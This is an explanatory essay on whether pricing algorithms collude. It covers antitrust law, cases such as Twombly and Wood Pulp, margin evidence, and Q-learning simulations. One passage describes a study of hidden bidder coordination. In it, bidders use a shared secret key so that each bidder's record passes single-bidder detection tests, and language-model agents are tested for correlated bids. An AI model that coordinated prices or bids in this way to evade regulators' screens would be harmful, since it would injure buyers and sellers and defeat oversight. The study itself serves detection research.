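# Why high profits alone do not prove collusion by pricing algorithms, and what evidence does

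## What competition law forbids and what economists call collusion

A pricing algorithm is a computer program that sets or recommends a seller's prices using data such as costs, past sales, the season and rivals' current prices. Airlines, ride-hailing apps and large online retailers all use them. Some follow rules that a person wrote, while others learn by trying different prices, recording the profit and moving towards the prices that have earned more.

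Pricing programs that learn worry economists and competition authorities because rival sellers' programs might end up charging high prices together without anyone having told them to. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Joseph Harrington (2018) imagines two online booksellers. Each manager buys a learning program without knowing that the other has done the same, and neither understands how the program works. Profits dip at first, then prices and profits climb. Both managers decide to keep the software, without ever having spoken to each other.

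To decide whether the booksellers have colluded, a lawyer looks for an agreement between them, while an economist looks for a mechanism that makes it unprofitable for either to undercut the other. A high price alone establishes neither, though it may be a reason to investigate. "High" here means above the competitive benchmark, or static Nash price, at which no seller could increase today's profit by changing only its own price. Economists call any price above that benchmark supra-competitive, whatever the cause.

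### What the statutes prohibit

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws any contract, combination or conspiracy that restrains trade between the states or with other countries. Since every contract restrains trade a little, the Supreme Court limited the section in 1911 to unreasonable restraints. Courts also treat these three terms as a single requirement, an agreement. The most recent appellate restatement, the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), describes an agreement in the traditional terms of a "unity of purpose", a "meeting of minds" and a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". A plaintiff must also show that the agreement was unreasonable, but courts presume this when competitors agree on prices. A price-fixing case therefore depends almost entirely on whether the sellers agreed, and a seller who decides alone to charge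 a very high price does not violate section 1.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between undertakings (businesses), decisions by their associations, and "concerted practices", where these may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its first example is fixing prices "directly or indirectly". The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors define an agreement as a concurrence of wills to cooperate. In a concerted practice, businesses do not reach an agreement but knowingly substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competition. They must concert with one another and then act on the market as a result.

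On paper this reaches further than the American rule, since it requires no commitment from anyone, but it still lets sellers respond to each other. The European Court of Justice's *A. Ahlström Osakeyhtiö and others v Commission of the European Communities* (1993), which lawyers call *Wood Pulp II*, is the usual authority for both halves of the rule. Each business must decide its own market policy independently, but it keeps the right to adapt "intelligently to the existing and anticipated conduct" of its competitors. Since that right covers anticipated conduct, on this wording a seller does nothing wrong if it leaves its price high because it expects a rival to match any cut.

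### From parallel prices to an agreement

Conspirators seldom leave a signed document, so American and European courts accept circumstantial evidence. They usually start with parallel conduct, in which rivals change their prices in the same way at about the same time. But rivals with the same costs and customers will often do that without conspiring.

The leading American decision is the US Supreme Court's *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007). Telephone and internet subscribers sued the regional companies created by the break-up of AT&T, alleging that they had all obstructed new entrants in similar ways and that none had seriously tried to enter a neighbour's territory. One chief executive had said that competing there could make money quickly, "but that doesn't make it right". The subscribers could not point to any meeting or promise, and the Court held that their complaint should be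 dismissed. It reasoned that parallel conduct is consistent with a conspiracy, but equally consistent with firms independently making sensible responses to the same market. A complaint must contain facts that suggest an agreement, not merely facts consistent with one. Even "conscious parallelism", in which the few firms in a concentrated market recognise their shared interests and price accordingly, is "not in itself unlawful".

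Under *Twombly*, a plaintiff must allege an agreement that is plausible, though it need not be probable. Later in the case, the plaintiff's evidence must tend to exclude the possibility that the defendants acted independently. The plausibility test comes before discovery, the stage at which plaintiffs can demand the other side's documents, partly because discovery in antitrust cases is so expensive. This timing is awkward in a case about software, because the code and training records that might show why prices are high stay in the defendants' hands until the plaintiff has passed the test.

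American judges call the additional facts that a plaintiff needs "plus factors". In a decision about pricing software shared by Atlantic City casino hotels, the Third Circuit listed three: a motive to join a price-fixing conspiracy, conduct against the defendant's own interest, and evidence implying a traditional conspiracy. It treated the list as open. The first two are usually weak evidence in an oligopoly, a market with few sellers, because they do little more than describe such a market. Every seller in it would like higher prices, so every seller has the motive. Declining to undercut rivals would be irrational for one firm among hundreds, but it makes sense when two or three rivals would notice the cut at once and match it. Particular facts can make these factors stronger evidence. The judges thought that casino hotels with emptying rooms had an unusually strong reason to cut rates,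 because guests gamble.

That leaves evidence of a traditional conspiracy, which mostly means evidence that the sellers communicated. Harrington reviewed the American cases and concluded that plaintiffs who persuaded a court almost always had proof of some overt act of communication. He reads the apparent exception, which antitrust lawyers call unnatural parallelism, as indirect proof that the sellers must have talked. An example is identical secret bids on a made-to-order item that nobody has sold before. Judge Richard Posner suggested in a 2002 opinion on corn syrup prices that the statute was broad enough to cover an agreement made without communication. He conceded in the same opinion that the general belief was otherwise, and he later withdrew the suggestion.

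European law reached a similar position in the Wood Pulp case, where the price level itself was part of the accusation. In 1984 the Commission found that forty pulp producers and three trade associations had concerted on prices, and it fined thirty-six of them. The producers announced their prices every quarter at nearly the same time, and the prices were identical for long periods. The Commission also argued that in parts of 1976, 1977 and 1981 the announced prices were artificially high, far from what normal competition would have produced.

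The European Court of Justice held that parallel conduct proves concertation only if concertation is "the only plausible explanation", and it appointed two experts to look for others. They found several:

- Paper makers had themselves asked for the quarterly announcements, because pulp accounts for 50% to 75% of the cost of paper and they wanted to plan.
- The announcements nearly coincided because news crossed the market in days or even hours. Buyers told one supplier what another was charging, some agents worked for several producers, and the trade press was lively.
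- Prices stayed level because each producer expected to lose its customers if it raised its price alone, and expected rivals to follow if it cut. Since total demand for pulp hardly responds to price, a general cut would only have lost them all money.

Other facts did not fit well with a cartel. Producers outside the alleged cartel supplied about 40% of consumption, and market shares had shifted over the period. The Court annulled the general finding on announced prices.

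The judges still upheld the finding against some American producers, who belonged to an export association. Its policy statement had members meet to fix recommended prices unanimously and give notice before departing from them. The judges thought it self-evident that these members had concerted on announced prices, and they rejected the objection that members did not always follow the recommendation. The finding failed against other producers in the same market, whose prices had run parallel in much the same way, because it rested on those prices and not on a written arrangement to fix them.

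### Collusion as reward and punishment

The experts' third explanation was that the producers kept prices up because each expected its rivals to respond to a price cut. The court in Luxembourg treated this as an innocent explanation, but it is close to how economists define collusion.

Harrington defines collusion as the use of strategies that embody a reward-punishment scheme, in which a seller keeps its prices high while its rivals do the same and cuts them if a rival stops doing so. He warns against mistaking the high prices this scheme produces for collusion itself. Government regulation can keep prices high without collusion, and a single seller can overprice on its own, though it will lose money by doing so. A colluding seller causes its rivals to charge more by making their future profits depend on their current prices.

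The sellers' rules must therefore respond to history. If a rival will charge the same price next month whatever happens this month, a seller that undercuts it doesn't reduce its own later profits, so a profit-seeking seller will undercut. This is also why the pulp experts' account falls slightly short of the definition. A producer may follow a rival's price cut to punish the rival, or because its own best price has fallen now that the rival is cheaper. The experts had no reason to separate these two motives.

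### When holding back pays

Some arithmetic shows how the scheme works. Much of the research on pricing algorithms uses one simulated market with two sellers, which became standard after Emilio Calvano and three co-authors ran influential simulations on it in 2020. Its details appear in a critical re-examination by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*. Each unit costs 1 to make. Buyers choose between the two products or buy neither, and if a seller charges p while its rival charges r, the seller's share of potential buyers is

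e^(4(2−p)) / (1 + e^(4(2−p)) + e^(4(2−r))).

Economists call this logit demand. The 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing. The products are substitutes but not identical, so a seller that charges slightly more than its rivals keeps some of its customers. A seller's profit is its share multiplied by p − 1.

| Situation | Seller's price | Rival's price | Seller's profit | Rival's profit |
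|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the competitive benchmark | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both at the monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| Seller undercuts a rival at the monopoly price | 1.66 | 1.925 | 0.412 | 0.200 |

The monopoly price, 1.925, maximises the two sellers' joint profit and gives each seller 51% more profit than the benchmark. But it is not stable if the market opens only once. If one seller charges 1.925, the other does best by charging about 1.66, which raises its own profit by 22%, from 0.338 to 0.412, and leaves the first with 0.200. Both sellers have this incentive to undercut. The only price at which neither seller can gain by changing its own price is 1.473.

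Now let the two meet again and again, and suppose each follows this rule: charge 1.925 as long as both always have, and after any departure charge 1.473 for ever. How much the future matters depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. A seller that sticks to the high price earns 0.338 in every period, which is worth

0.338 / (1 − δ).

A seller that undercuts earns 0.412 once and 0.223 in every period after that, worth

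0.412 + δ × 0.223 / (1 − δ).

Sticking is better when

δ > (0.412 − 0.338) / (0.412 − 0.223) ≈ 0.39.

This is the incentive condition. The numerator is what a seller gains by undercutting today, and the denominator is the difference between the profit from undercutting and the profit under punishment. The simulations use a discount factor of 0.95, which is well above the threshold, so sticking to the scheme is worth about 6.75 and undercutting about 4.65. At 0.3, undercutting is worth more, and the scheme collapses because the sellers are too impatient for the threat of punishment to deter them.

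The punishment can be temporary. Harrington works through a rule in which a seller answers any departure from the high price with low prices for a fixed number of periods, then goes back to the high price. In this market, a single period of low prices is enough to deter undercutting if δ exceeds about 0.65, because the undercutter gains 0.074 at once and gives up 0.115 in the next period.

If a rival never punishes and stays at 1.925 whatever happens, a seller can earn 0.412 in every period by undercutting it, which is worth about 8.23 at a discount factor of 0.95. Continuing to charge 1.925 is worth only 6.75, so a seller that does this is making a mistake, even though it looks just like a colluder from the outside.

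The condition shows only that collusion could last once the sellers reached it. Charging the competitive price of 1.473 in every period is also stable, at any discount factor. The condition is easy to meet when software changes prices often, because profits a day or an hour away are worth almost as much as profits now. A seller that discounts the future at 10% a year has a daily discount factor above 0.999. Proof that two algorithms could have sustained collusion is therefore weak evidence that they did.

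### Tacit collusion and the gap in the law

This arithmetic holds even if the sellers never talk. If each comes to follow the rule by watching the other's prices, the result is tacit collusion. It fully meets the economist's definition of collusion but usually not the legal one, because the sellers have communicated nothing except their prices.

Conduct can also be illegal without being collusion in the economic sense. Competitors who agree on a price and then all cheat have broken the law even if they never sustain a high price. "Prices are fixed when they are agreed upon", the Third Circuit wrote, quoting a 1942 Supreme Court decision.

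The law looks for communication, even though the harm comes from the scheme. Harrington offers a reason, which he presents as his own reconstruction and not as the courts' stated reasoning. Outsiders can see prices, but the scheme behind them is in the managers' heads. Judges who inferred a scheme from prices alone would condemn many innocent firms, so they ask for evidence of communication, the only thing that lets an outsider see what the managers had in mind.

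Learning algorithms fit this arrangement badly. The two booksellers' managers adopted their programs independently and did not foresee what would happen, so on Harrington's reading there was no meeting of minds and no violation of section 1. He doubts that a court would find that the programs themselves had agreed. He cites the philosopher John Searle's argument that a machine can manipulate symbols correctly without understanding them, which would rule out mutual understanding. Some lawyers he quotes answer that autonomy is no defence, since programmers can build compliance with the Sherman Act into the software. Harrington's reply seems right under current law. Compliance would mean that the programs send each other no messages beyond ordinary market data, and two programs that coordinate through prices alone already meet that standard, as two people would.

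Unlike a manager's pricing rule, a pricing algorithm's rule exists in code, so an investigator could in principle read or test it. Harrington builds on this to propose prohibiting certain pricing rules outright.

### Measuring how high the price is

Researchers who simulate these markets need a number for how far an outcome lies from competition. One is the profit gain:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

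The profit gain is 0 at the competitive benchmark and 1 at the monopoly outcome. The collusion index is the same fraction with prices in place of profits. The two can differ a good deal. If both sellers in the simulated market charge 1.70, about halfway between the competitive price of 1.473 and the monopoly price of 1.925, the collusion index is 0.50. Each seller earns 0.304, so the profit gain is 0.71. The profit gain is higher because profit rises steeply just above the benchmark and flattens out near the monopoly price. Results reported as profit gains will therefore tend to sound more alarming than the same results reported as prices.

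The name "collusion index" is unfortunate, because neither number contains any information about punishment. Calvano and his co-authors, whose simulations made the profit gain popular, themselves write in a passage that den Boer and colleagues quote that collusion "is not simply a synonym of high prices".

Two sellers who both charge 1.925 score 1 on both measures. They may be following rules that would lower their prices to 1.473 after the first undercut. Or they may be using a trial-and-error method such as Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation, and neither program has yet learned that a price of 1.66 would earn 0.412. Buyers pay the same in both cases, and the price records are identical as long as nobody undercuts. The question is what evidence could distinguish the two cases, and whether a court or competition authority would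 accept it as proof.

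## Margins and profits as evidence

An investigator who suspects collusion will probably look first at the margin, the gap between a seller's price and its marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit). Economists usually express it as a share of the price. In the simulated market from the previous section, the two sellers earn a margin of 32% at the competitive benchmark and 48% at the monopoly price. If both charge 1.70, the margin is 41%, which looks suspicious if you know that the competitive benchmark is 1.473. In a real market, the investigator can see the price and sometimes the cost, but not the benchmark, and several lawful causes could explain the gap between price and cost.

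### Lawful reasons for a high margin

The simplest explanation for high profits without collusion is that the products differ. Den Boer and colleagues point out that the simulated sellers earn a profit under competition only because of how the model describes demand. Some buyers like one product enough to pay a little more for it, so neither seller has to price at cost. The stronger those preferences are, the higher the competitive price.

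A firm can also have market power of its own. A company that owned both products would charge 1.925 for each, because some of the customers it lost by raising one price would buy its other product. It would earn a 48% margin, the same as a perfect two-firm cartel, without any agreement with another firm.

Scarce capacity also raises prices, even without collusion. At the benchmark, each simulated seller serves 47% of potential buyers. If each has room for only 43.5%, then at any shared price below 1.70 more buyers turn up than the sellers can serve. A price cut then brings in no extra sales, so prices will not stay that low. An 8% shortage therefore raises the price by at least 15%. Hotel prices rise in a similar way on the weekend of a big concert.

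Finally, rivals may match a leader's price increase without any communication. Judge Posner (2015), in *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation*, listed reasons why. They may think the leader understands demand better than they do, expect it to spend the extra money on improving its product and taking their customers, or fear that if they don't follow, it will cut its price again and win back the sales. A firm that matches out of this fear is colluding in the economic sense, while a firm that trusts the leader's judgment is not. American law permits both, and their prices may be identical.

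### Profit in the accounts

Even the margin is hard to measure, because company accounts do not record marginal cost. They sort the firm's spending into categories that suit tax authorities and shareholders. A software company that spends heavily on development and almost nothing on each extra copy can have a margin above 90% and still lose money.

Looking at overall profit instead does not solve the problem. Economic profit is what remains after a firm has covered all its costs, including the return its investors could have earned elsewhere. Franklin Fisher and John McGowan argued in a 1983 article in the *American Economic Review* that accounting rates of return are almost useless for detecting economic profit, mainly because accountants spread the cost of a machine over its life by a fixed rule, which may not match when the machine earns its money.

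Firms that earn the same economic return can report very different accounting profits. For example, two firms each buy one machine a year for 100. Every machine lasts two years and earns 10% a year on the money invested in it. The first firm's machines bring in 88 in their first year and 24.20 in their second, while the second firm's bring in 22 and then 96.80. Both firms write off 50 per machine per year. Once each has two machines running, the first reports a yearly profit of 12.20 and the second 18.80. Both firms' books value their equipment at 150 at the start of the year, so the reported returns are 8.1% and 12.5%. If investors can earn 10% elsewhere, neither firm makes any economic profit, yet the second appears about 50% more profitable than the first.

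### Misjudging demand

Even if the investigator knows for certain that the cost is 1 and the price is 1.70, whether that price is evidence of collusion depends on how readily buyers switch between sellers. In the simulated market, the differentiation parameter controls this. It is 0.25 in the standard version (the 4 in the demand formula given earlier is 1 divided by 0.25). A larger value means that buyers care more about which product they get and less about the price. Raising it to about 0.42 and changing nothing else gives the figures in the right-hand column.

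| | Parameter 0.25 | Parameter 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | 1.47 | 1.70 |
| Monopoly price | 1.93 | 2.09 |
| Collusion index when both charge 1.70 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Each seller's share of potential buyers at 1.70 | 43% | 40% |
| Sales a seller loses by raising its price 1% alone | 3.8% | 2.4% |

At a price of 1.70, the sellers are either halfway to monopoly or competing as hard as they profitably can. Sales figures do little to distinguish the two cases, because the sellers split the actual customers equally in both. The share of potential buyers differs by only three points, and an authority can rarely measure it because it would have to know how many people considered buying and did not.

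The last row does separate the two cases. A seller that sets its price independently chooses a margin equal to 1 divided by the percentage of sales it would lose from a 1% price increase. If that loss is 2.4%, the margin should be about 41%, which matches the observed margin. If it is 3.8%, the margin should be only 26%, so something is keeping the price above the independent level. To estimate the loss, the authority needs occasions when one seller's price moved and the other's did not, which are likely to be rare where pricing programs react to each other within minutes. Overestimating the loss can make independent pricing look like collusion, and underestimating it can hide a real cartel.

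The best-known attempt to separate collusion from other sources of high margins concerns American breakfast cereal. The industry had few firms, high margins and heavy advertising, and earlier researchers had treated it as a classic case of nearly collusive pricing. In *Measuring Market Power in the Ready-to-Eat Cereal Industry* (1998, published in *Econometrica* in 2001), Nevo estimated demand for individual brands and used it to divide the margins into three parts. One part came from differences between the brands, and another from each company owning many brands and pricing them together. Any remainder might come from collusion between companies.

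The first two parts accounted for most of the observed margin. A company that sells many cereals loses less by raising the price of one, since some customers switch to another of its cereals, just as they would if one firm owned both products in the simulated market. Nevo concluded that the prices were consistent with companies acting independently. Margins alone could not have supported this conclusion about conduct, and Nevo notes that it depends on the accuracy of the demand estimates.

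### Prices and profits in court

American judges rarely have a study like this to rely on, and in two appeals in the 2010s they gave high prices little weight. The first concerned the price of a single text message, which the four big US mobile carriers raised in ten separate steps between 2005 and late 2008. The price rose from as low as 2 cents, and more commonly 5, to 20 cents at all four carriers, although their costs were falling.

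When the case first reached the Seventh Circuit, in 2010, the judges called it anomalous that the carriers had raised prices while their costs fell. Falling costs give a competing seller a reason to cut its price and take customers from the others. Together with other allegations, such as an exchange of price information through a trade association, the increases were enough for the suit to proceed. In 2015, after three years of discovery, the same court ruled for the carriers. Posner accepted that the increases were evidence that the carriers were not trying to take sales from each other. But each could have decided separately that a higher price would be more profitable, and if customers had no attractive alternative, falling costs would make that decision more profitable still.

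The details of the market supported him. Heavy texters had moved to monthly bundles, so the customers who still paid per message sent very few. Sprint estimated that raising the price of a message from 10 to 15 cents would cost the vast majority of them an average of 74 cents a month. For most of the period T-Mobile charged 5 cents less than Sprint and does not seem to have gained many customers by it. The service was the same, but the people who cared about its price had left. In effect this raised the differentiation parameter, and with it the price that each carrier would have chosen alone.

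Posner also objected more generally to inferring guilt from high prices. If charging the same profitable price as one's rivals were illegal, a seller would have to work out which lower price was safe, perhaps by proving that it covered costs and a reasonable return. Courts would then be regulating prices as commissions once regulated public utilities. A firm entering a concentrated market at the going price would also be breaking the law, which would discourage the entry that might bring prices down.

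The second appeal concerned titanium dioxide, the white pigment in paint. Valspar, a paint maker, counted 31 parallel announcements of price increases by the pigment's producers over twelve years. It calculated that the producers had overcharged it by 16% on average, or $176 million on its purchases from DuPont. Hardiman (2017), in *Valspar Corporation v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours and Company*, wrote for the Third Circuit majority that the overcharge was real but "largely irrelevant", because a few firms can keep prices that high without agreeing. He wrote that Valspar's economist had "mastered the obvious" by showing that the market was ripe for such behaviour and that the firms in it behaved that way.

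The majority had particular reasons to discount the announcements. Industry contracts required notice before a price increase, so a producer that failed to match a rival's announcement gave up the chance to negotiate a higher price for that period. Matching carried little risk, since a producer could drop the increase later. Valspar had also avoided the increase, or won a reduction, about a third of the time.

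Another federal court had already reached the opposite result on substantially the same record. In the District of Maryland's *In re Titanium Dioxide Antitrust Litigation* (2013), a class of smaller buyers counted 25 parallel price increases between 2002 and 2010, compared with only one in the eight years before. No producer had withdrawn an increase during the later period, and 88% of the announcements came within thirty days of a trade association meeting. The judge ruled that a jury should decide the case, but the producers settled first for a total of $163.5 million, according to Berger Montague's *In re Titanium Dioxide Antitrust Litigation*, a summary by one of the buyers' law firms.

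The two courts disagreed mainly about the standard of proof. In Maryland the buyers had to show that conspiracy was a reasonable inference, even if it was not the only one. In the Third Circuit the evidence had to make conspiracy more likely than not, and in a market with few sellers it had to include more than economic evidence, such as signs that the firms had exchanged assurances. Judge Lawrence Stengel, dissenting in Valspar's case, shared the concern that the Third Circuit's standard makes liability least likely in the markets where parallel pricing does the most harm.

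### The case for counting margins

The best argument for using margins is that even weak evidence can raise the probability of a cartel. Suppose, for illustration, that one market in twenty contains a cartel, and that margins look high in 90% of the markets with a cartel and in 30% of the others. Finding a high margin then raises the probability of a cartel from 5% to about 14%, which is far too low for a verdict but a good reason to look further. Two more facts of the same strength, if they were independent of the first, would raise the probability to 59%. This is the logic behind the District of Maryland's insistence on viewing the record as a whole, since a judge who tested each fact separately and discarded it would never reach that probability.

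The weak point is the assumption that the pieces of evidence are independent. Having few sellers tends to produce high margins, parallel prices and a motive to collude, so finding all three may only reflect the small number of sellers. This would explain why the Third Circuit demands evidence of another kind, although Hardiman did not put it in terms of probability.

A change in the margin is usually better evidence of collusion than its level. Brand preferences, ownership and accounting methods tend to shift slowly, so they cannot easily explain a sudden jump. The Third Circuit gave some weight to such a change in the Atlantic City casino case. The guests alleged that between 2017 and 2019 the hotels' occupancy fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by 22%. Scarce capacity cannot easily explain rates that rise while occupancy falls. But the judges treated these figures as one allegation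 among several, at a stage where they had to assume that all the allegations were true. Later studies of German fuel margins and American rents also rely on comparisons over time. Demand can change quickly too, as the text message case shows.

### Coordination that leaves each seller's prices looking normal

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that ordinary prices do not rule out harmful coordination. They studied a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid, so the colluders are buyers who harm the seller.

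Suppose two bidders each submit bids that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If they bid independently, the higher bid averages 2/3. If they always bid the same amount as each other, it averages 1/2, so the seller loses a quarter of its revenue even though each bidder's own bids are spread exactly as before. Taking turns to bid high would instead raise the average winning bid to 3/4, although it sounds more like a conspiracy.

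The same arithmetic applies to sellers when the buyer takes the lowest quote. If two sellers each quote prices spread evenly between 1 and 2, the lower quote averages 1.33 when their quotes are independent and 1.50 when their quotes are always identical.

The bidders do not need to communicate to achieve this. In the construction by Xu and colleagues, public information explains only part of each bid. In each round, every conspirator combines a shared secret key with public data about the auction to generate the same random-looking number. Each then mixes this number with private randomness and rescales the result so that its own bids keep their usual distribution. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how closely the bids move together.

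Because the shared number is new in every round, one bidder's history looks the same as it would under independent bidding, both in the order of the bids and in their overall spread. A test that uses only that history and wrongly flags 5% of honest bidders will therefore also flag only 5% of conspirators, however much data it has. In simulations of up to 20,000 rounds, single-bidder tests did no better, while tests that compared pairs of bidders reliably detected the scheme. If the shared number partly carries over from one round to the next, however, it leaves a pattern in each bidder's own record.

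The scheme raised the conspirators' profits in every configuration the team simulated, as long as the outside bidders' bids also varied unpredictably. But it is not collusion in the economic sense, because it doesn't punish bidders who depart from it, and a bidder could earn more by following the shared number only partway. The coordination still harms the other side of the market, without changing any individual's prices.

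Whether this happens by itself is less certain. The team suggested that two firms using the same AI model might share their "random" choices without intending to. They ran twenty language models from nineteen developers, each under three prompts, in a simulated auction. After removing what the features of each order could explain, they found a small correlation of 0.053 between bids from two copies of the same model, and practically none between different models. Under the strictest analysis, the same-model correlation was clearly distinguishable from zero at only one of the five settings for how randomly the models respond, and even there it was negative for one of the nineteen developers.

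The researchers then chose a real market where a pairwise test might work, the auctions in which specialised firms bid to have their blocks of transactions added to the Ethereum blockchain. In 77,684 bids over 24 days, ordinary pairs of bidders already had strongly correlated bids. To keep false alarms at 5%, a screen would have to ignore any correlation below a threshold of 0.50 to 0.81, depending on how the team filtered out bidders with shared ownership or infrastructure. Collecting more data did not lower that threshold. The researchers estimate that a coalition of five bidders could take 4.6% to 10.6% of the sellers' revenue without being flagged.

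Much of the correlation came from single operators bidding under several names, which is legal. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators count independent decision-makers instead of trying to spot conspirators. The Herfindahl index is a standard measure of concentration that runs up to 1 for a single firm. On one day's data, it was 0.07 when they counted 40 bidding names separately and 0.23 when they grouped the names into 23 operators.

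## How learning algorithms reach high prices without colluding

The bidders that Xu and colleagues studied needed a shared key, or at least a shared AI model, to coordinate. But two pricing programs can reach high prices even if they share nothing except the market they sell in. Each program learns what a price earns only by charging it. If neither learns that undercutting the other would be more profitable, both keep their prices high, even though neither would retaliate against a price cut. Economists call this spurious collusion. Much of the evidence for it comes from simulations of a learning method called Q-learning.

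### Q-learning, step by step

A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each situation, or state, and a column for each price. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit the program will earn, now and later, if it charges that price in that state and makes its best choices afterwards. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, gave each program 15 prices, spaced evenly from just below the competitive benchmark to just above the monopoly price. The state was the pair of prices that the two sellers had charged in the previous period, so each table had 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 3,375 cells.

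In every period the program repeats four steps:

1. It finds the row for last period's prices.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate in that row, but sometimes picks a price at random.
3. It records its profit and the new pair of prices.
4. It updates the one cell it has just used.

The update is a weighted average of the old estimate and what has just happened:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × highest estimate in the new row).

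The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ is the discount factor. Suppose both sellers charged 1.925 last period, and the program's estimate for responding with 1.66 is 5.00. It charges 1.66 and earns 0.412. The highest estimate in the row for the resulting prices is 6.00. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the estimate for responding with 1.66 becomes 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.412 + 0.95 × 6.00) = 5.17. The other 3,374 cells do not change. Because the 6.00 is itself an estimate, an error in one cell can spread to others.

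The random choices in step 2 are called exploration, and without them the program might never try most prices. Calvano and his co-authors had the program explore less over time, picking a price at random in period t with probability e^(−βt). In the case they studied most closely, β was 0.000004, so the probability was 67% after 100,000 periods and about 2% after a million.

A single Q-learning program in a stable environment will eventually find the best policy, provided it explores enough. With two programs, each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing as it learns. No theorem guarantees that they will settle on stable choices, or that those choices will be good.

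### The result that opened the debate

Calvano and colleagues put two such programs in the simulated market described earlier. They started each table at the values a seller would expect against a rival that priced at random. They did 1,000 runs for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, and stopped a run once neither program's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods.

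Nearly all the runs settled, almost always at prices above the benchmark but seldom as high as the monopoly price. The average profit gain was between 70% and 90% for every combination. When both programs settled on the same price, that price was 1.78 in almost a fifth of cases, which gives a profit gain of 0.87 but a collusion index of 0.68. The profit gain fell from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four.

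The programs learned very slowly. At mid-range settings, a run took 850,000 periods on average, which is about 24 years if sellers change their prices every fifteen minutes. The programs began to raise their prices much earlier, but the researchers acknowledge that the time scale is an open issue.

The researchers also ran the programs in conditions where collusion could not work. Programs without memory of past prices, which cannot punish a rival's price cut, earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. When the discount factor was 0.35, too low to sustain the monopoly price, the profit gain was 16%, and rounding the benchmark up to the next available price would by itself produce a gain of 12%. High prices appeared mainly where a reward-punishment scheme was possible. This pattern suggests collusion, but the researchers based their claim on a separate test, in which they forced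 one program to cut its price and recorded whether the other retaliated.

### High prices without memory or patience

Other Q-learning programs reached high prices without the conditions that collusion needs. In 2022 the economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes tested some programs that had no memory and others that maximized only current profit, so that later punishment could not affect their choices. The products were identical, which makes the competitive price equal to cost, yet the programs settled well above cost. In 2008 two computer scientists, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, found something similar in a market where sellers choose quantities. Their programs restricted output even more when they had no memory and placed no weight on future profit.

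Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, traced the 2022 result to how the programs explored prices. Asker and his co-authors had used a common technique called optimistic initialisation, setting every starting profit estimate far too high instead of having the programs explore at random. Each price a program tries earns less than estimated, so the program lowers that estimate and moves on to another price, until its estimates match the profits it has earned.

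The profit from a price depends on what the rival charges at the time. Suppose that cost is 1 and buyers will pay up to 2. A program that maximizes only current profit starts with a profit estimate of 2 for every price and has a learning rate of 0.3. It tries 1.70 five times, each time when the rival is cheaper, and sells nothing, so its estimate for 1.70 falls to 0.34. Later both programs charge 1.80, split the buyers and earn 0.40 each. A price of 1.70 would now earn 0.70, but the program will not try it again, because 0.34 is less than 0.40 and it never picks prices at random.

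The 2023 experiments compared optimistic and random exploration in the same market, with 15 prices and 1,000 runs per setting. Without memory, the randomly exploring programs almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while the optimistic ones settled much higher. With a one-period memory and a discount factor near zero, the optimistic programs still charged high prices and the randomly exploring ones still competed. The randomly exploring programs earned more than 80% of monopoly profit only when they were patient. Mixing the two methods gave prices in between, which moved closer to cost as random exploration increased.

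Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning advises against optimistic initialisation in changing environments, and a market with a learning rival is always changing. But a firm can still use it.

### Errors that keep two learners in step

Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza showed in 2022 how programs that start with high estimates and explore only a little can keep returning to high prices. They studied the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. Sellers choosing between two prices from the simulated market face this dilemma. The table shows the seller's profit.

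| | Rival charges 1.925 | Rival charges 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 1.925 | 0.338 | 0.118 |
| Seller charges 1.473 | 0.368 | 0.223 |

Programs without memory should learn to charge 1.473. Suppose instead that both charge 1.925, with an estimated profit of about 0.338, and explore only rarely. Occasionally one tries 1.473 and earns 0.368, so the estimated profit from charging 1.473 slowly climbs above 0.338. In the simplest version of the model both programs hold the same estimates, so they switch to 1.473 together. Each then earns 0.223, and because they update the estimate for 1.473 every period, it falls quickly. The estimate for 1.925 is still near 0.338, so both switch back.

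The programs alternate between the two prices and never learn what the high price earns when the rival charges the low one. More exploration breaks the cycle because each program then charges 1.925 against a rival's 1.473 often enough to learn that this earns only 0.118. Programs with neutral starting values also learn to charge the low price.

Prices keep moving in this account, but Q-learning programs with a one-period memory can also settle permanently on a single high price, as Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) proved in *Learning to Charge More*. In their model, the programs start with all value estimates at zero. They explore for a limited time, choosing prices with higher estimates more often, and then always charge the price with the highest estimate.

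Suppose both programs happen to charge 1.925 throughout the exploration phase. In the row for "both charged 1.925", the estimate for 1.925 rises while the estimate for every other price stays at zero. Once exploration ends, the programs charge 1.925 for ever, and its estimate moves towards 6.75. Undercutting a rival that never reacts would be worth 8.23, as calculated earlier, but the programs never try a lower price, so their estimates for lower prices stay at zero.

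The proof gives an explicit lower bound, greater than zero, on the chance of this happening. The bound counts only the single path on which every seller charges the high price throughout. With two sellers and 15 prices, the bound is at most about one in 50,000, and the researchers say it does not estimate how often lock-in occurs. The argument also works for any price that earns a profit, including the competitive one, so the early draws decide which price the market ends up with.

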